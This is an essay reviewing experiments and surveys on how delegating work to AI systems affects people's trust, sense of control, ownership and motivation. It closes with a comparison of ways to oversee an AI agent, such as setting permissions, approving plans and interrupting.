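An AI isn't a person like the stranger, but unlike the coin, it can judge better than its user. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this combination in 2016. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reports their finding that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the prediction.

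Letting people make small adjustments to a good algorithm's forecasts can get them to accept it with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the handler has to forecast how many messages will arrive each day. Alone, she is wrong by 10 on average, and the algorithm is wrong by 5. If she may move each of its forecasts by up to 2, her average error can't exceed 7, even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse. She keeps some say in the forecast, and her average error is still at least 3 lower than it would be alone.

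*Don't patronize me!* attributes the effect to a preference for authorship, which would explain why a small influence is enough. But people might equally want to adjust the forecast because they think they can catch the algorithm's mistakes and get better results. The finding also concerns people's willingness to use the algorithm, and doesn't show whether adjusting a forecast by two messages makes them feel in control of it.

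*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on how people weigh control against results. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.) Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each either left the final decision to the participant or made it for them, and each offered better or worse results. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income at an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest. In the third, they imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. They rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the algorithm when it offered more.

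| | Algorithm offers better results | Algorithm leaves the person the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Real £1 investment | +2.0 | No reliable difference |
| Imagined dating service | +1.3 | +1.7 |

Better results and a final say had much the same effect whether the human expert or the algorithm offered them. Participants showed no general preference for either in the investment experiments, but slightly preferred the expert in the dating experiment. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against results, and that how much each matters depends on the context.

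The dating experiment suggests that having the final say can matter more than accuracy, but comparing it with the investment experiments isn't fair. A 21% return is seven times a 3% return, whereas 95% accuracy is only a modest improvement on 75%. Control might have mattered more in the investment experiments too if the gap between the returns had been smaller.

The final say also differed in what it let people contribute. In the real investment, participants who had it could press "BUY!" or "ABORT!" for a trade that would be over within minutes. They had little basis for judging the trade and apparently saw no value in this approval-only role. People have views about whom they would like to meet, so a veto over a date lets them use knowledge that the expert and the algorithm lack. The handler might likewise give up approving routine refunds without regret, but insist on the final say over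 a complaint from a client she has known for years. She would be keeping that decision at least partly because she expected a better result.

### After the choice

Most of these experiments record whether people delegated and what they paid, but not how much in control those who delegated felt afterwards. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't show participants how each round had turned out. A premium measures what people will pay to avoid delegating, but they may be wrong about how delegating would feel. People may also prefer an option that they expect to give them less control, as the adults who rated household robots often did.

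Participants also decided throughout whether to delegate. Those who used an algorithm chose to, knew its success rate and could refuse the next one. The experiments therefore measured how much people value making a choice themselves when they already control who makes it. A handler who can switch the AI off has similar control, but one whose firm has imposed it does not, so the premium may understate what she has lost.

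We also can't estimate the value of a day's decisions by multiplying the price of one decision by sixty messages. Freundt and colleagues point out that people may value autonomy less the more of it they have, as with other goods. Their method measures the value of one additional choice, which may depend on how many choices a person already makes. For example, a handler might pay to keep the only interesting decision of her day but be glad to hand over the decision on her fortieth refund.

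Another difficulty they raise is that the preference appears only when someone offers people the chance to delegate. A person might pay to keep a choice and still be better off if somebody else had decided without asking her. A new handler might not miss paying refunds if an AI already did it when she started, while a colleague who has to agree to give up the task might resent the change. But Adam and colleagues found that people perceived more control when they started the delegation themselves, which suggests the opposite. To find out which is right, researchers would have to ask both handlers how they feel some weeks later.

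## Trust in an AI and the willingness to give up a task

People will pay to make a decision themselves, yet they also hand a great deal of work to AI. The obvious explanation is that they trust it. In Afiouni and Pinsonneault's model, trust also lets a worker delegate a task and still feel in control. But trust might make people willing to give up a task without making them feel in control of it afterwards.

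### Trust in the agent and confidence in the result

Trust is the expectation that an agent will do a given task well, while reliance is depending on it to do the task. Either can occur without the other. With forty messages left at five o'clock, the email handler may rely on the AI to answer complaints even though she half expects it to get them wrong. She may also trust it to write a letter to her favourite client but write the letter herself because she enjoys it.

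*Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023) instead defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, a definition common in management research. Handing over a task is one way of being vulnerable, so this definition almost guarantees that trust and delegation go together. If trust is defined as an expectation, researchers have to find out whether people act on it.

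The handler can also be confident that clients will get the right refund even if she doesn't trust the AI very much, because her confidence depends on her own checks as well as on the AI. If the AI gets 90 of every 100 refunds right and she catches eight of the ten mistakes, 98 clients get the right amount. With a worse AI that gets only 80 right, 99 clients would get the right amount if she caught 19 of the 20 mistakes.

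Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) build their analysis in *Trust and control* on this difference. They argue that control is opposed to trust in the agent itself but completes the overall trust a person needs to rely on the agent. Checks and guarantees can make up for doubts about whether the agent is able or willing to do the task. For example, the handler might at first expect the AI to get 99% of refunds right. She checks fifty in a week, finds three mistakes and corrects them. She now trusts the AI less, but she is surer than before that those fifty clients got the right amount.

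Checking can also increase trust in an agent because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, control may make the agent more willing or more effective. The handler's AI might improve if she turns each correction into a new instruction. But her checks are useful only if she can trust them too. She has to believe that the sent folder lists every message and that she still reads carefully at the end of the day.

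*Trust and control* also distinguishes control that prevents mistakes from control that prevents damage after a mistake. When the handler forbids the AI to answer clients who have mentioned a lawyer, she prevents one kind of mistake. When she approves drafts, any mistake is already in the draft, and she has to notice it before the client does. Approving drafts therefore requires more of her than setting a rule does, and less of the AI.

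### Substitutes or complements?

On one account, trust and control are substitutes, so the more a person trusts an AI, the less she needs to supervise it. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, link a "crisis of trust" to changes in how much autonomy people give an agent. After three wrong refunds, the handler might go back from arrangement C, in which the AI sends replies within her rules, to arrangement B, in which she approves every draft. An agent may also adjust its own autonomy if its confidence in itself or in the circumstances doesn't match the trust people place in it. An AI with permission to pay refunds might still ask for approval when an order's history is incomplete.

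On the rival account, trust and control are complements, because a way to intervene makes trust possible. A stop button lets the handler try the AI on real messages at little risk. If the AI does well, she has grounds for trusting it that she could not have got otherwise, even though the button doesn't make the AI any better at refunds.

Research on organisations supports both accounts. Lumineau and colleagues describe a case study of Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by photographers who worry about misuse of their pictures. Magnum screens new members for shared values, defines their copyrights clearly and limits their autonomy. According to the case study, these controls help members trust the cooperative, which has lasted for more than 75 years. One case can't show that controls generally produce trust, and Lumineau and colleagues also cite work in which controls undermined trust by signalling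 bad intentions. Studies of business alliances suggest that trust and control can be complements at one stage and substitutes at another. By analogy, the handler might need the approval step to start using the AI, but find it a nuisance six months later.

The analogy has limits, because much of the research inside organisations is about how controls affect the trust of the people being controlled. A clerk, for example, may resent a manager who reads all his letters. With an AI, such resentment is not a concern, and the question is whether the person checking it comes to trust it.

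The two accounts also address slightly different questions, so both could be true of the same person. The first is about how much supervision a person wants once she trusts an agent, and the second is about whether she will hand over anything at all.

### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would give to an AI agent. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to managing medication and reviewing job applicants. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which made 2,601 judgements.

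The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it. Answers ranged from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). Respondents used separate five-point scales to rate their trust in an AI agent, in a human worker and in a team of both. They also said how far the AI should lead such a team, how much collaboration the task would need, whether they expected to save money, and how worried they were about privacy and a less fulfilling life.

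People wanted to delegate most in travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of judgements and "none" in 16%. The communication tasks included drafting everyday emails, so the handler's work resembles some of the tasks people were most willing to delegate. However, respondents may have been thinking of their own messages rather than a firm's.

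Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each answer was related to the wish to delegate, holding the other answers constant. They also controlled for the area of life, respondents' backgrounds and their general experience of AI.

| One point higher on | Change in the wish to delegate (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| Wish for the AI to lead | +0.20 |
| Expected savings | +0.07 |
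| Worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| Collaboration needed | No reliable difference |
| Privacy concern | No reliable difference |

Having used AI for the same task before added another 0.16. Trust had by far the strongest association. The model predicts that someone who trusts the AI "a lot" with a task will want to delegate almost one step more than an otherwise similar person who trusts it "a little", for example "a lot" of the task instead of "a moderate amount". In a second analysis, each extra point of trust tripled the odds of a higher answer. That would raise a 40% chance of wanting the AI to do a lot or all of a task to about 67%.

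These are associations between answers that the same people gave within minutes of each other. Someone who hates dealing with airlines may rate an AI's ability generously because she wants to be rid of the task, so her wish to delegate leads to her trust. Some people may also give high ratings to anything about AI. The model doesn't separate this general enthusiasm from differences in how much one person trusts an AI with different tasks, which matter more here. The tasks were also hypothetical, and respondents might answer differently after an agent had booked them on the wrong flight.

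The survey gives conflicting hints about substitutes and complements. In mental health, people trusted the AI least (2.49) and thought the most collaboration was needed (3.54), as the substitutes account predicts. But they trusted it most in learning (3.33), where they also thought a good deal of collaboration was needed (3.37). Respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43) more than an AI alone (3.02), which favours complements. However, they trusted a human worker almost as much as the team (3.41), so perhaps they simply trust people. The question also didn't specify who the human in the team was, so we can't tell whether respondents would trust an AI more if they themselves could step in.

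### Execution by the AI, authority for the person

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues found a preference for what they call "bounded autonomy", in which the AI acts but a person keeps authority over important decisions. One respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask for approval before confirming them. For the handler, this is arrangement B for important messages and arrangement C for everything else.

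The counts support this preference for final authority less strongly than the examples do. They show more clearly that people wanted help. Of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, 66.2% asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, 48.0% asked it to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override, though many people may have taken that authority for granted because the question didn't mention oversight.

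The type of task made a large difference. In 91.9% of answers about coping with emotional distress, respondents asked for support, whereas in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, they asked the AI to act by itself. Some respondents wanted evidence of what the AI had done rather than involvement in the task. One would let an agent cancel a subscription if it showed proof of the cancellation. A person can use such proof to check whether she needs to act, but not to change what the agent has done.

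Trust also predicted whether people would pay for an AI to do a task. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of offering any money for a single use by 45%, but among people who would pay something, trust made no reliable difference to the amount. The median offer was $10. So people will pay to hand off some tasks, just as they gave up money in experiments to keep some choices, and the same person may well do both.

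### One AI, three tasks

Surveys can't show how trust develops as people watch an AI succeed and fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju report a preregistered experiment that measured people's trust and their reliance separately over 7,200 trials. The 240 participants, all American adults, used what they believed was a single AI system for three tasks in random order. The system was actually a script that answered correctly 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

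Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw whether the AI had been right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would be right on the next trial, and rated their confidence in their own ability. Good performance earned them a bonus of up to £3, so their choices affected how much they were paid.

Trust carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's final estimate for one task was ten points higher, her first estimate for the next was about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Some of this may reflect stable differences between people, since optimists give high estimates for every task. Participants who were generally more trusting of automation did start with higher estimates, by about eight points for each point on a five-point scale. But when the analysis left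 out participants' final estimates, expectations also depended on how accurate the AI had been in the previous task. Because the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience with one task changed expectations of the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. A sensible person who has just seen an assistant handle grammar badly might expect it to be a little worse at planning a trip, because the same weakness could affect both. The carry-over would be a mistake only if it were larger than the real connection between the AI's abilities justified. In this experiment there was no such connection, but participants had no way of knowing that.

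Within each task, the benchmark was Bayes' rule, which determines how far a rational person should revise a belief after new evidence. The revision depends on how firmly she held the belief before. Suppose a participant gives the AI a 60% chance of being right and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. If the AI's next answer is right, Bayes' rule raises her estimate by

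(100 − 60) ÷ (9 + 1) = 4 points,

to 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would take her to 62%. They were slow to reward the AI for correct answers and slow to penalise it for wrong ones.

The researchers measured how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking them before each task what they would think after one correct or one incorrect answer. The benchmark therefore depends largely on people's predictions about themselves. If participants overestimated how much a single answer would sway them, they would later look too cautious even if they responded sensibly to the evidence.

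The benchmark applies only to beliefs, not to decisions about when to delegate. Delegation departed from it only indirectly, because people acted on beliefs that lagged behind the evidence. A participant's odds of delegating were about 21% higher when her estimate of the AI was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when her confidence in herself was ten points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main influence on delegation, but by these figures the influence of self-confidence is not much weaker.

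If the results apply to the inbox, a handler who has seen an AI get every delivery date right will trust it too much when she first lets it pay refunds, because some of her trust will come from the earlier task. If it then does badly, her trust will fall more slowly than it should. She would also learn more slowly than the participants did, because they saw the correct answer after every trial, whereas she may hear about a wrong refund only if the client complains.

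### What workers say about their own jobs

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs after considering whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job. For 46.1% of the tasks, their average response to automation was still positive. When workers favoured automation, their most common reason, chosen in 69% of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work.

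Workers also answered an open question about how they saw themselves using AI. In their answers, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling, and 45% of that group, or only about one in eight of all workers, mentioned a lack of trust in the AI's accuracy or reliability. This was the most common concern, ahead of losing one's job (23%). About one worker in twenty was concerned that AI lacks human qualities, and some of them spoke of losing creative control or wanting to keep making decisions themselves. A more reliable AI would not remove these workers' reason for keeping a task.

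Shao and colleagues also measured human involvement on a five-level scale, from an AI that handles the task alone to one that can't function without a person's continuous involvement. Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership. Editors were the only group that mostly chose the highest level. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of the tasks, agreed with them on 26.9%, and chose a lower level for the rest.

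Shao and colleagues interpret this gap as a desire for more human agency, but the wording of the question doesn't quite support that reading. It asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or may think the AI would do the task badly without her. The second reason is about results and should weaken as the AI improves. Wheeler and colleagues used almost the same question and called the answer "desired collaboration". They found that it was unrelated to the wish to delegate, but this doesn't show that wanting to be involved is unrelated to that wish.

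People may also give up a task because they don't care about it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit et al., 2026) measured how strongly workers' wish to delegate a task depends on how pointless it feels. The pointlessness scale used five statements, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task scored one standard deviation higher on this scale, the wish to delegate it was 0.39 points higher out of five, and the collaboration that workers thought necessary was 0.22 lower.

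For the tasks they found most pointless, workers preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and they cared less about explanations. The researchers' examples of such tasks included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents, which can matter a great deal to other people. A clerk may gladly hand over loan applications and never look at them again, even though an applicant's house depends on the decision. Her willingness is weak evidence of whether she trusts the AI, and no evidence of whether she feels in control of its decisions.

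### The measurement that is missing

Across these studies, people who trust an AI more are more willing to let it do a task. The surveys show this in what people say they want, and the experiment shows it in what they choose. None of the studies shows that trust makes people feel in control, because their main measures don't include that feeling. Wheeler and colleagues asked each respondent some twenty questions about every task, but none about how much control the person would feel. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs, trust, self-confidence and delegation.

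People who differ in their sense of control could therefore give the same answers. One handler trusts the AI with refunds, feels sure that she can get clients their money, and gladly hands the task over. Another trusts it just as much and hands the task over to save time, but feels that she no longer controls the refunds. Both would report high trust and a strong wish to delegate, although only the first supports the human-in-control model.

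Researchers still need to ask people who have already handed over a task to rate their control over the outcome. They could then test whether this feeling mediates the effect of trust on delegation, meaning that trust makes people willing to delegate because it makes them feel in control. The rating would have to be separate from confidence in the result, since an airline passenger may be certain that the plane will land safely and still feel no control over the landing. The handler should therefore rate both how likely clients are to get the right refund and how far she could make sure that they do. If trust raised only the first rating, it would have made her more confident in the result without making her feel more in control of it.

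An experiment could test whether trust in an AI and control over it are substitutes or complements. Suppose researchers randomly assign refund handlers to an AI that is correct 95% of the time or one that is correct 75% of the time, and show them its true record. Half of the handlers in each group get a button that lets them recall any refund within an hour. After a few weeks, all of them rate their sense of control and decide whether to keep delegating. If trust and control are substitutes, the button should increase the sense of control more for handlers with the weaker AI. If they are complements, a good record should make more difference to handlers who have the button.

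If trusting handlers delegate because they feel in control, those whose AI has the better record should report feeling more in control. The difference in delegation between the two groups should also shrink when researchers compare handlers who feel equally in control. Some doubt would remain even then, because the researchers would have varied the AI's record and not the feeling itself. They could vary the feeling more directly by giving every handler the same recall button and letting only half of them practise with it beforehand.

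## What people report after AI has done part of their work

Since 2025, researchers have asked people how they felt just after an AI had done part of a realistic task, such as an email, a story or a quality check. They asked about control, motivation, enjoyment and ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own). The answers are often mixed.

### From AI back to solo work

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025). Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. After each task, all participants rated how in control, motivated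 and bored they felt, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025).

The AI improved the work it helped with. Performance reviews became longer and more analytical, for example, and emails became warmer. This advantage disappeared when people did the next task alone. Their sense of control rose. However, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom increased by an average of 20%, according to *Research*, a summary by the researchers on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website. Motivation and boredom both stayed fairly steady among people who had worked alone throughout.

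This steady group makes the result more convincing. Without it, the changes could have happened simply because people were tired by the second task or found it duller than the first. But a rise in people's sense of control between the two tasks still has two possible explanations. The AI may have lowered it and solo work restored it, or the AI may have done no harm and working alone just feels unusually free afterward. If people rate their control at 4 out of 7 with the AI and then at 5 alone, the first explanation is right if the solo group gives 5 both times, and the second is right if it gives 4 both times. Wu and colleagues report in their summary that the AI reduced people's sense of control and that solo work restored it, which supports the first explanation.

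Wu and colleagues partly attribute the loss of motivation to a loss of control, because people who aren't fully in charge of a text may feel less connected to the task. But motivation fell after people had regained control. A contrast between the two tasks fits this timing better, since writing an email from scratch may seem more tedious to someone who has just watched an AI produce one in seconds. If the email handler's AI breaks down on Thursday, she may feel more in charge of her replies that day but enjoy writing them less.

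An experiment by Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak shows more clearly where such a fall begins and ends. About 270 professionals wrote a text typical of their jobs, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Some wrote it themselves, some copied and pasted an AI's answer, and some collaborated with the AI. The collaborators wrote a draft and then used the AI to refine it, according to the abstract in beSpacific's piece of nearly the same title. Everyone then wrote a second text without AI.

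People who had copied the AI's text rated their ownership of it nearly 20% lower than people who had written by hand, but they rated their enjoyment and satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher. On the second text, their satisfaction dropped to 21% below that of people who had written by hand both times.

Copying also lowered people's confidence that they could do such work without AI, and this confidence did not recover after the second text. A person who doubts she can do a task is less likely to feel that she could take it back from AI. The collaborators showed no comparable losses. However, the experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, and neither it nor Wu's comparison of successive tasks can show what happens to someone who uses AI every day for a year.

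### Approving a story

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing a writing task between a person and an AI. On the first day, 285 students had 105 minutes to write a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day, they had the same amount of time to write another with ChatGPT 3.5, using one of the three arrangements, assigned at random.

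| Arrangement | Idea and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI, with the student accepting or rejecting | AI, with the student accepting or rejecting |
| Human Creativity | Student, without AI | AI, with the student accepting or rejecting |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

Human Confirmation was a strict version of the approval-only role. Students could prompt the AI and reject what it wrote, but they were told not to contribute their own ideas at any stage.

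After the second story, students in this group were less satisfied with the writing process than students in the other two groups. They also found it less flexible and felt less confident of achieving their writing goals with it. They credited the AI with a larger share of the story but rated its help as less effective. The total time students reported spending did not differ reliably between the arrangements, so the other two groups kept a part in the work without clearly spending more time on it.

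Students in the Human Creativity group, like those in the Human Confirmation group, could only accept or reject the AI's drafts and edits. But they had supplied the idea and the outline, and they were more satisfied. People therefore seem to dislike having only a veto at every stage, from the first idea to the last edit, rather than having only a veto over the wording.

The evidence on flexibility is weaker. Hosanagar and Ahn asked, "Did the writing process allow for flexibility to achieve what you wanted?" In the Human Confirmation group, the average answer showed a reliable fall, from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, and the other groups showed no comparable fall. But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the changes directly, the difference between groups was not statistically significant, so the others may have fallen only slightly less. Everyone also wrote without AI first,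 so fatigue or fading novelty may account for some of the fall.

None of the questions asked students how much control they felt. The closest question was about their confidence in achieving their writing goals, which resembles Afiouni and Pinsonneault's definition of human-in-control. But a student could be confident because ChatGPT writes well, without feeling she has any influence over what it writes.

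The students also wrote essays about the experience, and Hosanagar and Ahn used an AI model to sort 270 of them by theme. Students who had only approved the AI's work expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI, though only the difference in partnership remained statistically significant after correcting for testing ten themes. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". Surprisingly, this group did not clearly differ from the other students in complaints about lost authorship or a suppressed personal voice.

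Perhaps the students disliked approving because it gave them worse stories. Raters scored every story out of 7, and the change in scores from the first day to the second was 0.43 points less favourable under Human Confirmation than under Copilot. The 0.27-point gap with Human Creativity was not statistically significant. If worse stories were the reason, a better model should make the approval-only role more satisfying, and current models are far stronger than ChatGPT 3.5. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to outlast such improvements because they think it reflects a basic desire to exercise judgement. That is plausible, but only repeating the study with a stronger model could show whether people still dislike approving stories they have little to complain about.

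However, better prose would not necessarily give the students more influence. Hosanagar and Ahn measured how similar the stories in each group were to one another, with higher scores meaning more alike. The average was 0.65 for stories written without AI, 0.71 under Human Creativity, 0.74 under Copilot and 0.78 under Human Confirmation. If thirty students each approve a competent story and the stories are much the same, few of the students can have got the story they would have written themselves.

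### Accepting or rejecting on a production line

In *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025) studied approval in a more routine task. Their 102 participants worked on a simulated production line in a laboratory. An earlier thesis, *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations* (Passalacqua, 2024), describes the procedure and analyses data from 99 of them. Participants inspected 30 snowshoes, six of which had a defect, and finished assembling the sound ones. During training, they had to show they could find the defects without help.

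One group then worked without AI. In a second group, the AI recommended a decision on each snowshoe, and participants accepted or rejected it, knowing that it would be wrong once in 30. A third group simply followed the AI's decisions, knowing that they were always right. (The "AI" was really a program that displayed a prepared answer when a participant scanned a barcode.)

Participants answered three questions about autonomy, which Passalacqua describes as a sense of control in one's work. Those who followed the AI were the fastest and most accurate group, but they reported reliably less autonomy than those who worked alone. As with full automation in Ueda's tracking experiments, the best results did not bring the strongest feeling of control. However, the questions covered participants' freedom at work, not whether they could make sure that each defective snowshoe was caught.

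Passalacqua and colleagues recommend "confirm-or-override" systems, in which a worker can accept or reject each of the AI's decisions, partly because they think these systems support autonomy. The thesis reports that participants felt more autonomous when they could reject the AI's decision than when they had to follow it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Participants who could reject decisions also did not differ reliably from those who worked alone, so their sense of control could have been close to that of either comparison group.

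About thirty participants also inspected a second batch of snowshoes. On average, they rated their autonomy during the first batch at 4.2 out of 5 if they worked without AI, 3.4 if they followed the AI and 3.3 if they could reject its decisions. This group is too small to rule out that being able to reject decisions benefits people's sense of autonomy, but its ratings show no sign of a benefit.

The veto made a clearer difference to how people saw the work. Participants who could reject the AI's decisions found the task more meaningful than those who followed them, and were more motivated by a belief that it was important. Both results were only just significant, and the right to decide may not explain them, because the two AIs also differed in reliability. Participants with the veto knew that their AI would make a mistake, which gave them a reason to look at every snowshoe that the other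 group, whose AI was always right, didn't have. They may therefore have valued being needed more than being in charge.

"Accept or reject" also gave these inspectors more influence than it gave the students. A snowshoe either has a defect or doesn't, so an inspector who rejects the AI's answer chooses the only other one, and her training lets her choose well. A story has countless possible versions, so rejecting one does little to produce the version the student has in mind. For the email handler, approving a refund is like inspecting a snowshoe if the only question is whether the client is owed the money. Approving a reply to an angry client is more like approving a story.

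### Asking people directly about agency

In Wenting He's *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (2026), 162 Chinese university students had 20 minutes to compose 30 seconds of music on a "cyberpunk" theme. The study used an eight-item questionnaire to measure people's sense of agency during the task. Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment had no such measure.

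With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and students developed the melody and structure. With medium automation, it produced short musical ideas that students reworked and combined. With high automation, it composed the whole piece from a prompt, and students could make at most one small edit, such as deleting a segment. The table shows their average sense of agency on a scale of 1 to 7.

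| Musical training | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.92 |
| Six years or more | 5.18 | 4.63 | 3.45 |

Students' sense of agency fell at each step, most of all among trained musicians. At the medium level, students changed the AI's material extensively, which preserved more of their sense of agency than a single edit did, but not all of it. The experiment had no group that composed without AI, so we can't tell whether chord suggestions had already lowered the ratings.

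The result for trained musicians fits a pattern in Hosanagar and Ahn's data, where students who had written well without AI did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other arrangements. More skilled people have more to contribute, so they may lose more when a system keeps them from contributing. A handler with ten years' experience of angry clients might therefore mind an approval-only role more than a colleague who started last month would.

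He proposes that automation reduces effort, that making less effort weakens people's sense of ownership, and that this in turn weakens their sense of agency. The ratings fit this sequence, but students gave them all after they had finished composing, so the last step could run the other way. Feeling little agency may have led some students to feel that the music wasn't theirs.

Less formal evidence suggests that the order of contributions matters too. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people write supportive messages in online mental-health communities. One user felt surest that a response was their own when they wrote it first and then had the AI strengthen it. Another felt that they had mostly edited the AI's work, and thought it would have been better to write first. The collaborators in Lee's study also drafted first, and they kept their sense of ownership. But Hosanagar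 and Ahn's Copilot group shared the work with the AI from start to finish and was about as satisfied as the group that supplied its own outlines, so writing first is probably not the only way to feel involved.

In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people who had used an AI writing assistant said they felt in control because they could write their own text, the assistant didn't nudge them, and it left them much of the writing to do. These answers fit the do-or-decide account well. They also show why that account is hard to test with writing tasks, since someone who writes more of a text usually decides more about it too.

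### Control, ownership and enjoyment

People can like a form of AI help that makes them feel less in control. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people used AI to write about things they were grateful for. They rated co-writing, in which the AI suggested text, as more usable than scaffolding, a less direct form of help, but scaffolding gave them a stronger feeling that the writing was their own. Among co-writers, those who accepted more suggestions reported less control. This association doesn't show that accepting suggestions reduced their sense of control, because people who cared less about the exercise may have both accepted more suggestions and felt less involved.

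Personalizing an AI doesn't necessarily preserve a person's sense of control. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), participants whose AI writing assistant drew on passages they had highlighted while reading made about 590 edits on average, compared with about 1,850 in a baseline group. They also reported less autonomy and less ownership (3.7 compared with 4.8). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of satisfaction alone would not have revealed the difference in autonomy. With fewer than fifty participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

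When Wu's participants returned to solo work, they showed the opposite pattern, feeling more in control but less interested. Because these feelings can change separately, Hosanagar and Ahn's satisfaction ratings can't be used as a measure of control. The students who only approved may have felt powerless, bored, or disappointed by a dull story.

Feeling ownership of a text also differs from feeling in control of the outcome. The email handler may feel that a refund notice isn't her writing and still be certain that she can get the client the money. She may also feel that an apology is entirely hers while knowing that the parcel's arrival depends on the warehouse. Most of these experiments measure people's relation to the text or the task, so they provide more evidence about authorship than about whether people feel able to get the result they want.

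### Tasks that nobody wants to shape

Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that their Human Confirmation arrangement may suit routine, repetitive tasks that give people no personal satisfaction and require no more understanding than the AI has. Students may want a story to be their own, but few people feel that way about a delivery date. This suggestion fits workers' readiness to hand over pointless tasks and people's lack of interest in having the final say over a £1 investment.

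The snowshoe experiment somewhat supports the reply, since inspectors with a veto found the work more meaningful than those without one. But it also shows that other arrangements can involve a person less than approving does. If the handler doesn't care how the AI phrases a delivery date, she may not want to read the draft at all, and under arrangement C she wouldn't have to.

Emails and performance reviews are ordinary office work, but using AI for such tasks lowered people's sense of control in Wu's experiments, and copying AI text lowered their sense of ownership in Lee's. Participants hadn't said they would rather not shape these tasks, so the results don't refute the reply. They do show that a manager can't assume workers are indifferent to a task just because it is common.

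The reply is also more about satisfaction than control. A person who doesn't want to shape a task may not mind losing control of it, but she has still lost it and might say so if asked. To show that approval *preserves* the sense of control in routine work, researchers would have to find that people who only approve the work feel as able to get the right result as people who do it themselves. The snowshoe ratings come closest to such a test, but they are inconclusive.

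Few jobs consist only of routine tasks, and an approval-only system lets the handler only approve or reject each of the sixty messages, including the few she would want to shape. The same limit applies when she reviews an AI agent's actions instead of text, because rejecting an action doesn't make the one she wanted happen.

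## How oversight of AI agents affects trust and the sense of control

In an approval-only role, a person responds after the AI has produced its output. An AI agent takes many smaller actions before producing a result, so a person can also step in earlier. She can set permissions before the agent starts, approve its plan, approve each action, or watch it work and interrupt. Afterwards, she can review what it did and undo some of it. These designs differ in what she sees, what she can still change and how much attention they require.

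### Five ways to oversee an agent

Suppose the email handler's AI is now an agent that looks up orders, writes replies and pays refunds.

| | What she sees | What she can change | When | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | Kinds of action the agent might take | What it may do alone, must ask about or may never do | Before any task | Some thought at the start, then little |
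| Approving a plan | The intended steps, often without the details | The steps and their order, if she can edit them | Before the agent acts | One careful reading per task |
| Approving each action | One action, such as a refund and its amount | Whether it happens | Just before it happens | A short interruption every time |
| Watching and interrupting | The agent's actions as it works | Anything it has not yet done | During the task | Constant while she watches |
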